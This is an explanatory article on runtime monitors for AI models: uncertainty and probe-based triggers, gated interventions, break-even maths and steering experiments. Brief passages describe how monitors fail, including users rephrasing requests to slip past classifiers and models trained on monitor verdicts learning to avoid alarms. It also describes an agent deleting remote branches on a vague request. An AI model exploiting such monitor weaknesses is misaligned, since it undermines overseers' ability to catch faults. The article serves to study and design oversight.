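# When an AI Monitor Should Intervene: Uncertainty Triggers, Feature Triggers and Combined Gates

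## What a runtime monitor does and how it can go wrong

A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI model's work while the model runs and can let an output through, change it or stop it. Companies attach monitors to chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring and intervention tools as nearly universal among frontier AI systems (the most capable ones), although developers vary in how rigorously they apply them.

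A runtime monitor allows or blocks an AI agent's command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor the AI company built for its own coding agent, gives a typical example. A programmer tells the agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored only on the programmer's machine and others on a remote server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the remote branches, selects those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The monitor would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.

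The programmer may also have wanted what the agent was about to do, in which case the block interrupts the programmer without preventing any harm. The monitor has no direct access to the programmer's intention, only to the wording of the request, the command and, in some systems, the computations inside the model that produced the command.

### Tokens, probabilities and activations

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. OpenAI gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The model generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the lengthened text to generate the next, until the answer or command is complete.

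At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. These output probabilities give a first indication of how sure the model is. In OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion who performs with a symphony orchestra, it assigns 97.23% to "Art" and 1.39% to "Sports". For a headline about a new smartphone, it assigns practically 100% to "Technology". An operator could set a minimum confidence and send every headline below it to a person.

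The same guide gives a cautionary example in which a model had to judge whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer certain questions. The article only partly covered two of the questions. The model answered "False" for one of them with a probability of 99.14% and "True" for the other with 99.59%. Output probabilities measure how strongly a model favors an output, and a model can strongly favor a wrong one.

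A language model computes its output probabilities from the input using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each layer transforms the data into a more abstract representation (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). These representations are long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) examined small models including Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers at each layer. A person cannot read these lists directly, but some patterns in them track properties of the text, such as its topic.

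A probe is a small classifier that learns to pick out one of these patterns. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind trains probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers run labelled examples through the language model and record the activations at one middle layer. They then fit a list of weights, *w*, so that the weighted sum of the activations comes out high for attacks and low for harmless requests. In its simplest form the probe averages this sum over all *n* tokens of a request, where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations:

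score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable capability could double the total.

A text classifier takes only text as input, such as the user's request, the model's answer or the agent's command. It is often a language model itself, and it works even where the operator has no access to the monitored model's internals. It can check a request before the model answers, but it can't check the answer until some of it has been written. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that a probe can stop an answer before the problematic words appear. Khatri's software runs probes on live systems, but with vLLM, a common program for serving language models, the model produces at least one more token after the one that triggers the probe.

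### What a monitor can do

A monitor's interventions range from adding a note to stopping the AI entirely. How drastic an intervention is doesn't determine how easily someone can reverse it.

| Intervention | What happens | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The monitor adds a note to the text that the model reads next; the work continues | The note is easy to remove, but an action that went ahead may be permanent |
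| Request to re-check | The model receives an instruction to look at its last step again | Only if the system kept the earlier answer |
| Steering | Software shifts the model's activations during generation | The operator can switch it off at any token; text already written stays |
| Fallback | A different model takes over the request | Yes, if the user can return to the first model |
| Block | The answer does not appear, or the command does not run | Usually: someone can still approve it later |
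| Human review | Work stops until a person decides | Yes, at the price of waiting |

A warning about deleting the branches would be milder than a block, but if the deletion went ahead anyway, the branches would be gone. After a block, the programmer could run the same command a minute later.

Deployed systems soften their stronger interventions in several ways. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that passes a biology request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, when a classifier fires. For conversations with Opus 5 itself, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again. In the coding agent, a blocked command goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to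 find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the agent stops and a human takes over. According to Anthropic, this arrangement keeps mistaken blocks from causing much disruption, since most of them lead to only a single retry.

The operator must also decide what happens when the monitor doesn't return a verdict in time. The system can let the output through ("fail open") or stop it ("fail closed"). Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety monitors, where unchecked output is worse than a truncated answer.

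### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor's signal is the number it computes for each case, such as a probe's score. The trigger is the condition the signal must meet for the monitor to act, usually that the score is above a threshold. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 commands, of which 50 are faulty.

| | Faulty command | Good command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor fires | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Monitor stays silent | 10 | 931 | 941 |
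| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The monitor fires on 19 of the 950 good commands. These are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is their share of all good commands, or 2%. The monitor also lets through 10 of the 50 faulty commands. These are misses, and the miss rate is their share of all faulty commands, or 20%. Because the two rates have different denominators, false alarms can outnumber the faults caught when faults are rare. If only 5 of the 1,000 commands were faulty, the same monitor would catch 4 of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

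Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Goel and colleagues chose the threshold where the share of faults caught exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because ordinary programming requests can resemble requests for an attack. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

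### Detecting a fault and correcting it

An intervention can help or harm even when the detector's error rates stay the same, because those rates only measure when the trigger fires. Suppose the monitor in the table has the agent redo all 59 flagged commands. If the agent fixes 24 of the 40 faulty ones and spoils 3 of the 19 good ones, the number of good commands rises by 21. If it fixes 6 and spoils 9, the number falls by 3. An evaluation therefore has to run the same tasks with and without the intervention and count each outcome as repaired, damaged or unchanged. The repair rate is the share of all faulty outputs that the intervention fixes (6 of 50 in the second case), and the damage rate is the share of all good outputs that it spoils (9 of 950).

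In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for AI agents. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run would fail. On held-out tasks the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. On 100 questions that require the agent to combine several facts, this intervention left the success rate at 70.3% when the agent ran on GLM-4.7, but lowered it from 64% to 38% when the agent ran on MiniMax-M2.1.

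Nearly all of the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on runs that were about to succeed. An agent that already had the right answer abandoned it after the rollback and began needless searches, which triggered more interventions until the agent reached the limit. For a third model, Qwen-3-8B, intervening at random moments, as often as the critic did, lowered the success rate from 57% to 49%. Intervening at the moments the critic chose lowered it to 51%. The harm came mostly from interrupting the agent at all, so better detection could have removed only part of it. Even a perfect critic, which intervened only on runs that were going to fail, would have raised the success rate by only an estimated 4 to 8 percentage points.

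A detector can also correctly flag a case that needs no intervention. Goel and colleagues gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98 for every model), but they did not predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer (AUROC 0.47–0.53). One intervention made the model regenerate the suspect step. Afterwards the probe fired on 32–39% of the corrupted problems instead of 96–100%, so by the monitor's own measure the repair had largely worked. But the answers did not improve, and the intervention made correct solutions wrong nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. Most of the models solved fewer than a third of even the clean problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

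How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on the model that receives it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes experiments that inserted a low-confidence label into derivations that were correct so far. With this label instead of a high-confidence one, the share that stayed correct fell from 92.6% to 89.1% for a Qwen model and from 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4.

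The right intervention also depends on why the output is faulty. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes of failure in coding agents. The task may be too hard for most models, which calls for stopping or asking a human. The model may be too weak, which calls for a stronger one. Or a single attempt may have gone wrong, in which case a retry has a real chance of succeeding. On public records of agents fixing software problems, a score based only on how many other models had failed a problem reached an AUROC of 0.92 without any information about the run. Predictors that read the run reached about 0.62 and did not measurably improve on predictions from problem difficulty and model identity. These predictors were fairly simple, but more generally, a monitor can predict failure well by detecting hard problems, where a retry is least likely to help.

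Goel and colleagues argue for reporting repairs and damage separately, since the same net result can hide very different risks. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), for example, coding agents received written interventions as they worked. Some unsolved tasks became solvable and a few solved ones failed, so the changes partly cancelled out. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found 25 more corrections than regressions on mathematics problems over three repetitions. That figure alone could mean 30 corrections and 5 regressions, or 130 and 105.

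### Kinds of gate and ways to fail

A gate is the complete rule that determines when a monitor acts, including its signals, its thresholds and the way it combines them. The simplest gates use one trigger. An uncertainty trigger fires when the model's output appears uncertain, for instance when the probability of its chosen tokens drops below a set level. A feature trigger fires when a probe or a text classifier detects a particular topic, behaviour or internal pattern, regardless of the model's uncertainty. A conjunctive gate acts only if two or more triggers fire together. Operators often run a conjunctive gate as a cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute determines which cases go to a second check that uses more.

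Any of these gates can intervene in the wrong cases. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, built a monitor to counter social stereotypes. Its signal rose when a model favored the stereotyped answer over "not enough information". In one question about age, the text stated that the son had previously been caught drinking and driving, and the model used this to answer correctly with "the son". That was also the stereotyped answer, so the signal rose to its maximum, the monitor intervened, and the model changed its answer to "not enough information". On questions whose text contained the answer, the monitor spoiled 3,112 correct answers and repaired 761 wrong ones. Five of the six models with complete results became less accurate on these questions, while all six became more accurate on questions whose text did not contain the answer.

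A gate can also fail to trigger because the fault shows none of the signs it checks for, and such failures are easy to produce. In the arithmetic experiments of Goel and colleagues, the four models that ran without extended reasoning each wrote 258 solutions and never expressed doubt in words. For the models with published figures, the peak spread of output probabilities separated corrupted problems from clean ones no better than chance.

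Finally, people and models can adapt to a gate. A user can rephrase a request until the classifier no longer flags it. A developer who uses the monitor's verdicts to train a model may produce one that still has faults but no longer triggers alarms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that using monitors this way risks making them less reliable.

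## When a correction does more good than harm

When a monitor flags a possible fault, whether it should intervene or leave the output alone depends on how likely the output is to be faulty, how often the intervention repairs faulty outputs, and how often it spoils good ones.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance that an output is faulty, given the monitor's signal. The intervention repairs a faulty output with probability *r*, and each repair is worth *V*. It spoils a good output with probability *d*, and each spoiled output costs *L*. Every intervention also has a fixed cost *c*, such as computing time or a user's wait. The expected gain from acting is

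gain = *prV* − (1 − *p*)*dL* − *c*

which is positive when

*p* > (*dL* + *c*) / (*rV* + *dL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, where *r* and *d* cover only the outputs on which the monitor acts. In the earlier example, the agent redoes 40 faulty and 19 good commands. If it fixes 6 and spoils 9, then *r* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.47. If repairs and damage carry equal weight and there is no fixed overhead, the break-even probability is 0.76. Only 68% of the flagged commands are faulty, so acting on them does more harm than good. If the agent instead fixes 24 and spoils 3, the break-even probability falls to 0.21, well below 68%, so the same alarms are worth acting on.

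An intervention that never spoils anything breaks even when the probability that something is wrong equals *c*/(*rV*), so a slight suspicion can justify it if the fixed cost *c* is small relative to *rV*. If *c* exceeds *rV*, no degree of suspicion is enough.

Vasudev and colleagues give a simpler version, *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*), which weighs repairs and damage equally and leaves out the fixed cost. Their *p* is the agent's failure rate over all tasks, so the rule helps an operator decide whether to switch the monitor on at all. They tried it on ALFWorld, a simulation of household robotics. In a 50-task pilot, the agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of the failing runs (*r*) and disrupted about 56% of the successful ones (*d*), which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The rule therefore predicted a small gain. On the full 202 tasks, all four versions of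 the intervention raised the success rate, and the best raised it from 5.8% to 8.6%. On question-answering tasks, where the agents succeeded more often, no version helped any of the three agents.

A 50-task pilot gives only a rough estimate. With a success rate near 11%, it contains about five successes, and the damage rate is calculated from those alone. When an agent rarely fails, the repair rate has the same problem because it is calculated from the failures.

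The rule also requires a reliable *p*. Vasudev and colleagues tested one agent on 100 questions, and it answered 57% correctly without their critic, the small model that predicts failure. With the critic, its success rate was lower at all six thresholds they tried, ranging from 43% to 54%, and did not rise steadily with the threshold. Some of the variation between thresholds may be chance. Even after recalibration, the critic's predicted failure probabilities for this agent differed from the observed rates by about 14 percentage points on average.

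### Abstaining or switching to another model

Withholding an answer is easier to analyse than correcting it, because the result does not depend on how the model responds. In papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow developed the classical rule for when to abstain. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and giving no answer as a loss of *c*, the rule is to abstain when the chance of error is at least *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which *c* is 0.2, so a classifier with two possible labels answers only when it is more than 80% sure of one of them.

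Chow's rule is the break-even formula with *r* = 1, *V* = 1 and *d* = 0. Abstaining always removes the error at a fixed cost *c*, so an operator needs to know only *p* and the costs. A correction may leave the fault in place or create a new one, so the operator must also measure how often each happens. Even for abstention, the rule is optimal only if *p* is exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice.

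Handing a case to a second model is a kind of correction. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy is to call the second model only when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. This agrees with the break-even formula. If *p* is the chance that the first model is wrong, *r* the chance that the second is right when the first is wrong, and *d* the chance that the second is wrong when the first is right, then *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d* is the second model's chance of being right minus the first's.

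The first model's confidence is a sufficient trigger if the second model is equally reliable on every case. It can fail badly if the second model is a specialist, because the first model may be least sure about cases outside that specialty, where the second model does even worse. Confidence is also a poor trigger where the correct labels are themselves random. The first model is unsure in these cases, but calling a second model doesn't help because it can do no better.

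### Rare faults make most alarms false

Precision is the share of alarms that are true, which is also the average of *p* over the flagged outputs. If *b* is the share of all outputs that are faulty, *t* the share of faulty outputs on which the trigger fires, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this to the monitor from the earlier example, which catches 80% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

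| Faulty outputs | Faults caught per 10,000 outputs | False alarms per 10,000 outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If its intervention breaks even at a *p* of 0.40, acting on every alarm does more good than harm only when more than about 1.6% of outputs are faulty. Below that rate, the operator needs fewer false alarms or a less harmful intervention.

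The break-even rule applies to each output, whereas precision is an average over all the outputs a gate flags. A gate with a precision of 60% may flag many outputs whose *p* is only 0.2, and correcting those does more harm than good even though the gate is beneficial overall. The threshold should be where the least suspicious outputs it flags still break even.

Base rates had a large effect in a medical experiment in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Language models checked messages for hazards that required action, such as drug interactions or suicide risk. Half of the 400 cases were vignettes written by a physician, and 66% of these contained a hazard. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 6% of these contained one. The model Qwen 2.5 7B raised 84 alarms on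 the vignettes, and 62 were correct. On the real messages, it raised 21 and only 3 were correct, even though it raised false alarms on a smaller share of the hazard-free cases (10% against 32%).

### A gated correction on mathematics problems

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to apply the rule to a real gate. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 problems in its test set. They prompted the model to begin each step of its solution with the word "Step" and to put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the model's activations just before each "Step" and just before the marker.

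Right and wrong solutions had similar activations in the early steps but diverged in the late ones. A linear classifier that used activations from the late steps predicted whether the answer would be wrong with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and measures based on the model's token probabilities reached about 0.77.

The gate fired on 12.3% of the problems, just before the model wrote its answer. The researchers then either inserted text that prompted further checking or steered the activations towards longer reasoning. They also applied each intervention to every problem, without the gate. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

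| Intervention | On every problem | Only on flagged problems |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steer the middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

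The gate prevented nearly all the damage from the inserted sentences, but two of those sentences still did slight harm on the flagged problems. Steering, which the researchers applied weakly, helped a little even without a gate, so the gate had less damage to prevent.

For the "Step" intervention, Sun and colleagues report that the gate flagged 90 wrong solutions, of which 26 became right, and that 14 right solutions became wrong. They don't give the number of right solutions flagged, but it can be inferred. A firing rate of 12.3% on 1,319 problems means about 162 alarms, which leaves about 72 right solutions. The following values are therefore inferences:

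- The repair rate among flagged solutions, *r*, is 26/90, or 0.29.
- The damage rate among flagged solutions, *d*, is 14/72, or 0.19.
- The break-even probability, with equal weights and no fixed cost, is 0.19/(0.29 + 0.19), or about 0.40.
- The precision of the gate, 90/162, is about 0.56.

Since 0.56 exceeds 0.40, the intervention should help, and it did. The net gain of 12 solutions is 0.91% of the 1,319 problems, which matches the published figure and supports the inference. Without the gate, the same intervention lost about 21 solutions overall, so it must have lost about 33 on the problems that the gate excludes.

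The net gain is small. If spoiling a right answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, the break-even probability rises to 0.57 and the gain disappears. Each additional right answer took between 13 and 14 interventions, so the fixed overhead of each intervention must stay below about 7% of the value of a right answer. Chance may also explain part of the gain. If the intervention were equally likely to repair and to spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would still occur about 8% of the time.

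The error predictor also transferred poorly to other tasks and prompts. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and to 0.64 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It fell furthest, to 0.60, on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer prescribed a format. An operator who tuned the gate on formatted solutions could therefore lose most of its ability to detect errors by changing the prompt.

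A predictor's weakness matters less where errors are common. On MATH-500 the model got 63.6% of the problems wrong, so even a monitor that picked problems at random would have a *p* above 0.40. Steering every problem with a direction derived from GSM8K raised accuracy from 36.4% to 38.2%. But the repair and damage rates may also differ between tasks, so an operator would have to measure them again for each one.

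### Correcting missed hazards in clinical triage

Basu and colleagues tested whether information inside a model can be used to correct its mistakes. Of the 144 hazards in their 400 cases, Qwen 2.5 7B missed 79 and Steerling-8B missed 93. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

The researchers tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

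- **Concept steering.** Steerling-8B passes its computations through 33,732 labelled concepts. The researchers overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard.
- **Feature clamping.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen. The researchers held the top 20 at the average level they had in the hazards that Qwen caught.
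- **Activation patching.** They took the average difference between Qwen's activations for caught and missed hazards at layer 22, and added it while the model wrote its answer.
- **Separator steering.** They did much the same at layer 23, where the hazard probe worked best, and tested higher strengths.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
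| Concept steering, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Same change to random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Feature clamping | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Separator steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

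The researchers ran concept steering on all 400 cases, but the table's concept counts cover only the physician's vignettes. Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts, so its repairs probably came from disturbing the model in general. Strong separator steering looks more specific. At strength 5 it gained a net 10 cases, while a random direction lost 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

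Separator steering at strength 10 is worth using on hazards under the break-even rule, even though it leaves 60 of the 79 misses unrepaired. It does so little damage that it breaks even at a *p* of 0.20, and Qwen missed 55% of the hazards. Concept steering is not worth using on the physician's vignettes, because it breaks even at 0.73 and Steerling-8B missed 64% of the hazards in them.

These counts leave out the 256 benign cases. In deployment, messages aren't labeled as hazardous or benign in advance, and steering that makes a model more likely to report hazards could cause false alarms on the 216 benign messages that Qwen had judged correctly. The hazard probe could act as a gate to prevent steering on most of these messages, but the experiment did not combine the probe with steering.

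The number of missed hazards is also uncertain. The researchers counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained phrases such as "call your doctor", but counted answers that advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider as misses. Scored with a better list of phrases, Qwen caught 73% of the hazards instead of 45%, and the misses fell from 79 to 39. The researchers point out that the flaw affected answers both with and without steering. Still, some of the 19 repairs may only have changed the wording of answers that were already adequate.

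### Why a good hazard detector may not correct errors

The hazard probe estimates whether a message is dangerous, but the *p* in the break-even formula is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, and the model can answer a dangerous message correctly. To correct Qwen, the researchers needed a direction that separated missed hazards from caught ones, and the one they found had an AUROC of only 0.814. They computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so that figure may be too high.

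A direction that detects the right property may still be a poor one to steer with. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detection and steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A good probe gives little weight to activations that vary widely for unrelated reasons, whereas steering tends to work better along the difference between the average activations for examples with and without the property. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had 21–64% of the effect of steering along that difference, when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

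Sadeghi and Becker also used a probe as a gate. They asked the models factual questions and steered them towards answering "I don't know". Without a gate, this turned 18–44% of the wrong answers on which a model was inconsistent into abstentions, but also 1–7% of the right answers. In Llama, the gate cut the loss of right answers from 7% to 2% and kept 65% of the benefit. In Gemma, it prevented almost none of the loss. When gated and ungated steering lost the same share of right answers, gated steering produced more of the wanted abstentions in all three models. Steering corrected few wrong answers, and random steering corrected about as many.

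Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar gap on 1,273 medical exam questions. Liu tried to correct errors on questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly in repeated attempts. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy, and the probe's score for a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (−0.002). The same code changed how often the model refused requests, so the steering itself worked. However, the probe was weak, with an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. A small network trained to adjust the activations did somewhat better than fixed steering, correcting 140 answers and damaging 104.

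Liu also had the model criticise and revise every answer. This corrected 133 answers and damaged 208, and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 63.0%. From these figures, the repair rate was about 0.34, the damage rate about 0.24 and the break-even probability about 0.41. Only 31% of the original answers were wrong, which is below the break-even probability. A gate that selected only answers with a *p* above 0.41 might have made revision useful, provided the two rates stayed the same on those answers.

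### Acting on the probe's verdict directly

Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods of this kind do not reliably turn internal information into corrections, and suggest that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models. They also propose working around it by using the probe as an independent monitor that sends suspect cases to a person.

A monitor can use the model's answer as well as the probe's score. If the probe indicates a hazard and the answer contains no urgent advice, the answer is probably wrong, and the monitor can override it or call a human without steering the model. In a yes-or-no decision, reversing the answer corrects every wrong answer and makes every right answer wrong, so *r* and *d* are both 1. With no fixed cost, the break-even probability is *L*/(*V* + *L*). If missing a hazard is five times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should override a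 "no hazard" answer when the chance of a hazard exceeds one in six.

On Basu and colleagues' cases, this would have worked far better than steering. The probe was 96.25% accurate, so it made 15 errors in 400 cases. Qwen's answers, as first scored, had 119 (79 missed hazards and 40 false alarms).

The probe may do less well in practice. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the physician's vignettes, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only a message's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.964 at the first layer, before the model had done most of its computation. Much of its success may therefore come from the messages' vocabulary, which would make that success weaker evidence that the model had recognised the danger and failed to act on it. A test on real messages alone would help, but they include only 12 hazards,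 too few for a firm result.

Overriding works in triage because knowing that the answer is wrong also reveals the right one. On a mathematics problem, a probe can detect that the answer is probably wrong without providing the correct number, so the monitor can only withhold the answer, try again or hand the problem to someone else. Withholding can be useful even with a weak detector. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers that the probe rated most reliable, accuracy was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points.

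### Do the results hold for larger models?

Basu and colleagues tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best models of 2026. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, 2026) studied emergency triage with more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. The stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95–0.99. By default, all but one of the models caught 94–100% of the emergencies.

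The exception was ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini. In an earlier test on the same cases, it had caught only 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without referring more patients unnecessarily. The preference doesn't explain everything, since using GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the service did at the same false-alarm rate.

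A capable model may thus be good at telling hazards from safe cases but still miss many hazards because it applies the wrong threshold. That is easier to fix than Basu and colleagues' results suggest, since the operator can state in the prompt how serious each kind of error is, or apply a threshold directly to the model's probability. But the smallest models hardly responded to such prompts unless they reasoned before answering, and the Claude models moved in the right direction by less than the instruction called for.

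The gap between reasoning and decision also appears small in frontier models working on cancer cases. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1–9.1% of items, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. This figure is based on what the models wrote, so it isn't directly comparable with a probe's reading of activations.

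Steering can change what larger models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. But a model that abstains less isn't necessarily right more often. Larger models may also resist steering somewhat more. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), when steering pushed models off topic, Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself in 3.8% of trials, compared with less than 1% for smaller models.

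Some evidence suggests that gated steering can correct errors. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* presents MERA, a method that steers only when a probe predicts an error above a calibrated threshold, and steers more strongly when the predicted error is larger. It generally improved accuracy on simple multiple-choice tasks. According to *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), MERA is designed mainly for tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended text. Basu and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against several particular ways of steering small models, but they do not show whether better-calibrated interventions or larger models would do better.

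## Triggers based on the model's uncertainty

An uncertainty trigger estimates *p*, the chance that an output is faulty, from how sure the model appears to be. The common signals are token entropy, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, disagreement among repeated answers, and the confidence the model states in words.

### Measuring uncertainty

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If these tokens have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

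*H* = −(*q*₁ log₂ *q*₁ + *q*₂ log₂ *q*₂ + …)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. A small margin indicates uncertainty.

| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 bits | 0.85 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.23 bits | 0.05 |
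| 0.50, and fifty others with 0.01 each | 3.82 bits | 0.49 |

Entropy and margin can give different pictures of the model's uncertainty. When two tokens are about equally likely and the rest are improbable, the margin is close to zero but the entropy rises only moderately. The entropy is high but the margin stays large when one token is much more likely than any other and the remaining probability is spread over many tokens.

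The model computes these probabilities anyway, so both signals require almost no extra computation. However, the operator needs access to the probabilities, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models do not consistently provide them. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests computing the entropy of a finished answer with a separate open-weight model, whose parameters are public. The result reflects the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's.

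Token entropy also rises when a model is choosing between two wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains that they sampled several answers to the same question, used a language model to check which answers imply each other, and grouped those together. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version that then applies the formula above to each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times. If seven answers mean 1912, two mean 1915 and one means 1921, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits, however the model phrased them.

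This version needs only text, but it takes a lot of computation. Such methods typically generate five or ten answers per question, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). They also depend on the answers varying when the model is unsure, but *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that answers from models trained to follow instructions may differ little in meaning even then.

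Finally, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage after each step.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Almost none |
| Margin | Probabilities of the two likeliest tokens | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Text, with repeated sampling | Several more answers, plus comparisons between them |
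| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens |

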